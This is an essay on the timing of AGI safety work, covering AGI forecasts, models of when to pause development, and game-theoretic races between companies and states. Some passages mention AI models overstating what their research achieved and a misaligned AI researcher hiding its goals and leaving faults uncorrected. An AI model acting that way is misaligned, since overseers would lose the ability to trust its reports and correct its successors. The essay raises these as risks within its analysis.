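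Sotala and Yampolskiy replied with a comparison to asteroids. Even on a pessimistic estimate, an impact that threatens civilisation happens once in 100,000 years, which makes the chance about 0.1% in the next century, and scientists still consider the subject worth studying. AGI within a century seemed considerably more likely. They also considered whether anyone could do useful work yet. Nobody knew which sciences safe AGI would require, and value learning alone might need economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers. If these researchers needed decades, they would have to start before AGI was near.

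The asteroid comparison only partly answers Nordmann, who objected that people could put their attention to other uses. But so few people worked on AGI safety in those years that it diverted little attention from other problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy said much less about the objection that later work would be better targeted, which is the hardest of the three to dismiss.

### What the forecasts are worth

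Anyone who decides to delay safety work needs some idea of how long they have. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought experts could not provide one, and they cited an explanation by Stuart Armstrong, who wrote with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2014 about the poor record of AI forecasts. People become good at prediction when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a forecast of AGI in forty years can't be checked for decades, and people may have forgotten it by then.

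Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed a great deal. Ord noted in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years until AGI to about five within five years. If the original forecast had been right, the wait would have fallen only to about 45 years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people shrank by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

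Forecasters still disagree widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AGI early, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for automating all remote work. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing AI already counts as AGI.

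The idea that AGI is far away is no longer much of a reason to delay safety work. Even people with "long" timelines now often expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which used to count as short. Ord also thinks it is a mistake to wait for the date to become clear, because it probably won't until AGI is nearly here. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient forecast to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

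### Work that gains from waiting and work that does not

Early safety work may turn out to be poorly aimed, a problem Ord called "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that AI was not the main danger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. They could have achieved more by waiting until they knew more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

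Against this he set four reasons for working early:

- **Course setting.** If people are heading in the wrong direction, they lose more the longer they continue.
- **Self-improvement.** A person who trains early, or an organisation that becomes more efficient early, has longer to use the improvement.
- **Growth.** Early work can produce more work later. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours of labour in the future.
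- **Serial depth.** Some tasks consist of stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and hiring more workers at the end does not help much.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. He recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040.

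Ord allowed exceptions to the plan, accepting that people might need early research to find out whether a risk was credible, to earn academic respect, or to keep a movement going. These exceptions cover a good deal of the safety research people wanted to do in 2014, so his argument is more a reason to choose early projects for what they lead to than a reason to stop doing them.

Safety research has since grown rapidly, so recruiting another researcher probably adds less than it did. Researchers can also now experiment on general-purpose AI, which makes nearsightedness a smaller problem, though they still have to guess how superintelligence will differ. Both changes strengthen the case for direct research.

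Ord nevertheless thinks that people who work on AI risk currently neglect slow projects. In *Broad Timelines* he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He also sees a reason to prefer direct work, because fewer people work on AI safety now than will later. Allowing for both, he guesses that if what would otherwise be someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time.

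### Dividing effort between early and late dates

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that safety researchers who think AGI will probably arrive late may still be wrong to concentrate on that case. Only people working today can help if AGI arrives soon, whereas many others will have had time to work on the problem if it arrives late.

His model assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of work is then worth less the more work there will be in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of AGI arriving soon, after researchers have done 100 years of work between them, and an 80% chance of it arriving later, after 1,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is proportional to

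0.2/100 = 0.002 if it prepares for an early arrival

0.8/1,000 = 0.0008 if it prepares for a late one

AGI is a quarter as likely to arrive early as late, but preparing for early arrival is 2.5 times as valuable. It remains more valuable until that work reaches 250 researcher-years, which is a quarter of the work on late arrival and so matches the odds.

Cotton-Barratt's formula also allows for nearsightedness:

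v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Safety work today can address AGI arriving within 20 years or AGI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on either case depends on how likely the case is, how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and how much total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate how the two cases compare on these three factors. The median estimates were that the early case is 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later case will receive 10 times as much total work. Multiplied together, these ratios make extra work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable.

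He then tried the opposite assumption, that today's work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Raising today's total by 1% then raises all later totals by 1%, so an extra unit of work keeps its value even if others have decades to add theirs. Its value depends on how much work people have already done. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work for a late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for an early one.

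Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early arrival. In the first model, the ratio is about 0.12 using everyone's lowest estimates and about 153 using their highest. He was more confident that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so people should do both. He added that people may avoid preparing for an early arrival because they will probably look foolish afterwards. Even if a 1% chance of early arrival was worth twenty years of someone's life, AGI will probably not arrive early, and the chance will then seem to have been zero.

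The early period in his model ends in 2035. Forecasters such as Ord now put their median dates only a few years after that, so the early case looks considerably more likely than his colleagues' figure of 0.22.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* applied similar reasoning to money and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. One of the funders it named was the FTX Foundation, whose money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. One of Cotton-Barratt's reasons for acting early had been that unforeseen events can ruin long-term preparations.

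### One pause, early or late

Near the end of development, the same choice comes up over months instead of decades. Suppose a company can pause development once, for a year, to do safety research before a rival catches up. It could pause early, while its models are still fairly harmless, or later, when they are more dangerous but can help more with the research.

Gan modelled an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Following the AI Futures Project's judgement, Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company developing the AI never slows down. In the model, capability rises so steeply at the end that three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

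A month's pause is worth taking when v is positive in the equation

v = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, measured by how much it reduces all later hazard. A is the sum of the monthly hazards from now until the end, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present model in use while development is stopped. The condition resembles Binder's.

At the start of the period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.0024, so v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or 0.117. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which is 75% when H is 1.386. A one-month pause lowers this probability to about 72%, and a twelve-month pause lowers it to 40%. The 40% is an assumption, because Gan fitted m to produce it.

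After about 16 months, v turns negative. By then, the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. At the end, pausing for a month would carry more than a 40% chance of catastrophe.

On these assumptions an early pause is better. But they leave out two reasons for learning late. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, as Bostrom assumes when he expects rapid safety gains once AGI exists. And what researchers learn from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. To include both, Gan compared a pause at an early date t1 with an equally long pause at a later date t2. The later pause is better when

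∫ₜ₂ᵀ λ(u)[e^(−z1(u)) − e^(−z2(u))] du > ∫ₜ₁ᵗ² λ(u)[1 − e^(−z1(u))] du + E2 − E1

T is the end of the period, and λ(u) is the monthly hazard at time u if there is no pause. z1(u) and z2(u) are the knowledge from the early and late pauses that is still useful at time u, so e^(−z) is the share of the hazard that remains. E1 and E2 are the hazards that build up during the early and late pauses. The left side is the extra protection that the late pause gives after t2. The right side is the protection that the company gives up between t1 and t2, plus the extra danger of pausing with a stronger model.

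Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hazard totals 0.2 between the two dates and 1.2 after the second. The early pause produces knowledge of 1, but only half of it applies to the later models, while the late pause produces 1.5. The hazard during the pause is 0.01 if early and 0.05 if late. The left side is 1.2 × (0.607 − 0.223), or 0.46, and the right side is 0.2 × 0.632 + 0.04, or 0.17. The company should wait, since pausing late leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe and pausing early leaves 56%. If instead both pauses produced knowledge of 1 and none of it faded, the left side would be zero, and the company should pause early, for a 41% chance of catastrophe instead of 50%.

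Gan ran the comparison for a one-year pause in which the company moves its computing power from capability research to safety. The table shows the remaining chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
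| Tripled | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | After 2.1 months | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | After 9.2 months | 30% | 27% |

Better research tools alone do not justify delaying safety work in this case. Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only if early knowledge also fades, and even then by just three percentage points. Whether the knowledge lasts matters far more than whether researchers wait, since losing half of it doubles the remaining risk. Researchers can already study how well it lasts by testing whether safety methods developed on one model still work on its successors.

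A legal limit on the monthly hazard could change the best date. In the last case in the table, if a regulator capped the hazard at 0.15 a month, only a pause starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 would comply. A year of research done earlier would produce too little lasting protection for the final models, and if the pause started later, the company would already have broken the limit. With a cap of about 0.05, no starting date would work, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

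The 75% figure is much higher than most AI researchers' estimates, but it does not affect the best dates in the table. Those dates depend on how steeply danger rises with capability, which nobody knows. Gan also compared only single pauses of equal length and left out the possibility that safety research speeds up capability. A company that can pause twice, or move staff to safety work without pausing, does not have to choose between an early pause and a late one.

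### Faster progress in late 2026

Gan's period begins with AI that automates software engineering, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already helping to build its successors faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

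The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR also states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. But METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away.

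Sotala and Yampolskiy explained why a doubling in the speed of AI development could give a false sense of security. If AI does its share of the research almost instantly, only the human share takes time. Development then goes twice as fast if people still do half of the work, and a hundred times as fast if they do 1%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, and progress up to that point gives little warning of it.

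Warning signs may also be hard to read. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

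When AI speeds up capability research, serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, matters more for safety research than Ord thought in 2014. If capability work that would have taken ten years takes five, a chain of safety studies that needs ten years will be only half finished, unless AI speeds up those studies too.

### Leaving safety research to AI

I. J. Good imagined in 1965 that a sufficiently docile machine could tell people how to control it. The modern form of this idea is for developers to build AI systems good enough to do safety research and have them do most of it. This is the extreme version of delaying safety work until it can be better targeted, since the researchers would be studying the systems that need to be safe, or their immediate predecessors.

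There are good arguments for using AI to do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, according to Gan. July calculations by METR (2026) suggest the same for research in general. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and if that code was as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. AI researchers could also complete a long series of studies, each building on the last, much faster than people could. And if AI is doing the capability research, safety researchers who work without it will not keep up.

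The first doubts are about what the models can do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a new training method. The researchers asked the models to find a method that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a broader Epoch AI test, in which none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

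One training method is a small sample, and models have been improving fast enough that the result may not hold for long. The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved, which is more worrying for safety research. Owen and Bye subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In capability research a false claim does limited damage, because someone can run the new method and see whether the score goes up. A false claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to catch, and people may discover the mistake only after they have relied on it.

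Because of this difference, AI could speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose people must do only 1% of capability research but 10% of safety research, because they cannot trust AI to check the safety work. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's reasoning, capability research could then go a hundred times as fast, and safety research only ten times. METR's estimate mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so it does not show that safety research has accelerated as much.

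A company that plans to leave safety research to AI may also run out of time. On Gan's full-speed path, models pass through the upper half of their capability range in the last three months, when most of the danger also occurs. The company may get an AI that excels at safety research only weeks before it needs the results, unless it slows development to use it. The plan therefore requires a willingness to pause and enough earlier safety work to make the AI researchers trustworthy. A misaligned AI researcher might hide its goals, as it might in Bostrom's tests, and could leave the next model's faults uncorrected.

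People can hand much safety work to AI before they decide whether to trust it completely. For example, if an AI finds a way around a model's safeguards, anyone can check the result by repeating the attack. Such work can wait for better models, and probably should when it depends on details that will soon change. Other work should not wait, because people need its results before they can safely leave the rest to AI. This includes learning to detect deception, testing whether safety methods carry over to stronger models, and finding ways to check research that people could not have done themselves.

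## Why might rivals build it sooner than any of them wants?

In the calculations so far, one decision-maker chooses the date. In fact, several companies and at least two governments are pursuing advanced AI, and each sets its own pace. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from this exchange and asked why coordination should be hard if both men want the same thing.

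One answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Even so, all the players may be worse off than if they changed their choices together.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first well-known model of this kind for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

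A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both have chosen safety s, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so it gains εs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. The cut pays as long as s is above one half, so both teams end up at one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams the same reasoning gives

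s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1.

Each of the two teams has a one-in-two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-two chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had the same chance of winning but an expected payoff of 1/2. The race has therefore halved both teams' expected payoffs.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. The table gives the chance of disaster their formulas produce.

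| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a wider range of capability, because skill then decides the winner and cutting corners gains little. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and the range of capability (μ) at 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is seldom weak.

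Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know has to choose a single level of safety to cover every position it might be in. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take risks.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.3. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it, while losing to the leader is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would overtake it.

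### Companies that share the danger

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

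Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win. In an invented example, winning is worth 10 to a company and a catastrophe is worth −100. Four companies are racing, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. A fifth company that stays out has an expected payoff of −15. If it joins, the risk rises to 16%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.84 × 10 − 16, or about −14.3. Joining is slightly better for it, although all five would be better off if none raced.

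This depends on a company having little influence over the total risk. If staying out would prevent most of the danger, it would stay out. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, the extra resources can also make it safer, because each company can fund both speed and safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the lost time. It uses the same 18-month run-up to AI that dominates top human experts as Gan's model of pauses, but with three equal companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company contributes a third of the hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. The companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research.

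The comparison turns on how much danger one more month of delay removes. A company racing alone accepts another month only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of what is at stake and κ how much arriving early improves the odds of winning it. With Gan's values, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound all three companies, none could gain on the others by hurrying, and each would have to take the whole hazard into account. They would then accept any month of delay that lowered the hazard by as little as 0.25%.

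| Arrangement | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize awarded regardless of speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 69 months would suit the companies themselves, since Gan left out everyone else's losses. Competition therefore leaves them with over four years less than they would have chosen to take. But Gan assumed the 75% and the pace of the race, and chose κ so that three companies would race at that pace, so the 18 months is not a prediction. The model is better evidence that competition could produce a large gap than of how large the gap is.

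Dziuda, Bueno de Mesquita and their co-authors expect that if one company credibly commits to holding back, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down in response only if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of the companies' value. With the values above, they don't respond at all to a small act of restraint and respond only partly to a large one.

### Deciding when to stop

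*Racing to Ruin* is about two companies that watch each other, each advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing further can trigger a disaster that ends both companies' profits. This danger is a step risk because it ceases once both have stopped.

A company keeps going as long as the next step raises its profits, in proportion, by more than it adds to the risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. A step forward raises a company's profits by 0.3 if its rival takes the same step, and by 0.8 if the rival stands still, because the company then also takes customers from its rival. The companies should stop, in their joint interest, when the hazard reaches 0.3, after about one unit of time and a 22% cumulative chance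 of disaster. Competition can keep them going until the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units and a 78% cumulative chance of disaster.

The companies do stop there if each immediately sees what the other does. A company that stops knows that its rival will notice and would gain nothing by continuing alone. If they are slow to learn what each other is doing, a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

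Companies may also suspect that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In another example, where news takes two units of time to arrive on average, both companies always race if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop immediately or both race forever. Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely the more they trust each other to be rational. These thresholds are low because the example assumes a very dangerous technology that would bring disaster after one unit of time on average.

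Faster news about a rival does not always help. If each company thinks the other is 10% likely to be rational, cutting the delay from 2 time units to 1.25 removes the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each would then prefer to continue until it sees the other stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper published in September, models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only while the leading company's technology is ahead of that knowledge. The companies race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high. In between, either can happen, and both companies may prefer the slower course even though neither can bring it about alone.

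The September paper also covers models that a company has built but not yet released. In the middle range of danger, companies can sustain restraint only if they release new models fairly promptly, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build up a lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish a rival that speeds up, but to do so they need to see what it is doing. In the model where Armstrong and colleagues found knowledge dangerous, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react, so knowing a rival's strength only helps them decide how much to gamble. Gan's model includes a more radical kind of openness, in which every company would publish its capability research at once. None could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

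All this assumes that the companies know how dangerous the next step is. If they underestimate the danger, they will keep racing when they would otherwise have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that the logic of *Racing to Ruin* changes if the danger persists after development stops. Companies that already face a high risk of ruin then have less to protect, so greater danger makes them race for longer.

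### When a pause serves a state's own interest

People who think a moratorium is hopeless usually describe the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by assuming that states value being ahead of their opponent more than being safe. Under that assumption, any state that pauses alone loses security, and competition drives safety down to the minimum.

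Other writers think the race is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each player will cooperate if sure that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a "trust dilemma". They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to risk war between great powers and loss of control.

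A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out where one game turns into the other. If the other side has stopped, building the AI alone brings either victory or doom, while stopping too brings neither. Stopping is better when the probability of doom is above

1/(1 + d)

where d is how many times worse doom is than victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable. If it is only as bad as victory is good, the risk must exceed 50%. How terrible it would be to lose the race makes no difference, because nobody loses while both sides refrain.

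Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has an assumed 15% risk of losing control, while one that pauses develops superintelligence with no such risk. Racing improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control is worth −C. C can be larger than 1, so losing control can be worse than a safe win is good.

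The table applies their formulas to the harshest rivalry, with W at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. It shows how great the harm from losing control must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before each state prefers to pause.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses if rival pauses | Leader pauses even if rival races | Follower pauses if rival pauses | Follower pauses even if rival races |
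|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For two equal states, racing is the only equilibrium if the cost is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model race partly because it sets this cost at zero, which makes disaster no worse than losing to a hated rival. When the leader is well ahead, there is also a range of costs (1.4 to 3.6 in the bottom row) in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

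A threshold of 1.6 seems easy to meet for anyone who thinks the catastrophe might be extinction. It is low partly because of how Roussel and colleagues set up the choice. Their states can only pause completely or race. If a state could also relax its precautions slightly, it would gain a little speed for very little risk, and the threshold for a mutual pause between equals would rise to 4. Their model also assumes that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and that one of the two states still gets it. In the LessWrong post, a pause means that nobody gets it, so at the same 15% risk, doom must be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good.

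A government's decision depends on the danger it perceives. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Most of the government action the paper cites dates from 2023 and 2024, and a declaration of concern does not commit any country to giving up a lead.

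### How real rivals behave

American officials have often spoken as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collected such statements in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) but doubted that a race to AGI had begun. In China, the head of Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues.

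In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow capability research so that safety work could catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This fits the claim that competition pushes companies faster than they want to go. It doesn't show that a company would stop once it was certain that the others had, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each gains by continuing if the others stop. No company has yet faced that choice. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be public-spirited, since common rules relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

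The companies' agreements so far have not limited how fast they develop AI. That same month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them only to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, extra safety work is partly wasted without a speed limit. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also race faster.

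There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the main finding in its title. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type, in which two players choose in each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and whoever is ahead takes the prize, unless their unsafe steps have caused a setback. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. One who always plays unsafe against a safe opponent can expect 121.6, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Always playing safe is therefore an equilibrium only if constant unsafe play carries a setback risk above about 51%. The experiment supports the idea that followers take more risks, but because a setback hurts only the winner, it doesn't test whether fear of a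 shared catastrophe would restrain people.

The size of the lead is hard to establish. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. That suggests a gap of months at the time, at least for reasoning models. But companies build models well before they release them, so comparing public models can greatly understate a lead or show one that no longer exists.

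### Spending a lead on safety

A company or country that is ahead has room to slow down without being overtaken, so some people conclude that the more careful side should build up a lead and then use it to work on safety. The models partly support this view. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a leader with twice the lead takes twice the precautions, until it reaches full safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is also more willing to pause the further ahead it is. Bostrom's plan to hurry towards AGI and then pause depends on someone having such a lead.

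To use its lead for safety, a team has to know how large the lead is. Suppose that in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 1, a team believes it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the lead is really 0.2 and its rival knows this, the rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. The chance of disaster then rises from 70% to more than 90%. A cautious leader will keep part of its lead in reserve, which leaves less to use for safety.

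Slowing down also lowers the leader's chance of winning, even if it has measured correctly. In Gan's model, a company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If it spends the whole year on safety, its chance falls to a third. How much the world gains depends on whose AI is dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI matters, so a careful leader protects everyone. In Gan's, each of the three companies contributes a third of the hazard. Gan's earlier work assumed that a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If only the leader paused, the chance would fall only to about 67%.

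A leader may therefore prefer to use its margin to stay ahead. Americans who argue for racing treat a lead over China mainly as something to protect, and a company that has promised investors market leadership has a similar motive. A large lead can also make the follower harder to restrain. In the table for two states, the cost at which the follower would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6 as the leader pulls ahead.

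Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in which the leading company's decision to slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. The leader's technology is level with safety knowledge, and the rival is slightly behind. If the leader waits for the rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead slows down once it has caught up, both companies stay level with safety knowledge, and the leader is better off for having waited.

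## Can governments delay development, and would a delay help?

If a company slows down on its own, a rival may overtake it. A government can require every company in its territory to slow down together, and a treaty can extend that requirement to other countries. A delay is worth imposing only if it stops the work instead of moving it elsewhere, and if people use the extra time to make the launch safer.

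### Giving up the technology

Bill Joy suggested in 2000 that researchers might have to give up some lines of AI work. Few later writers on AGI went as far, and most of those Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed rejected giving up a whole technology. The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepted only "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban particular dangerous lines of work and let general research continue.

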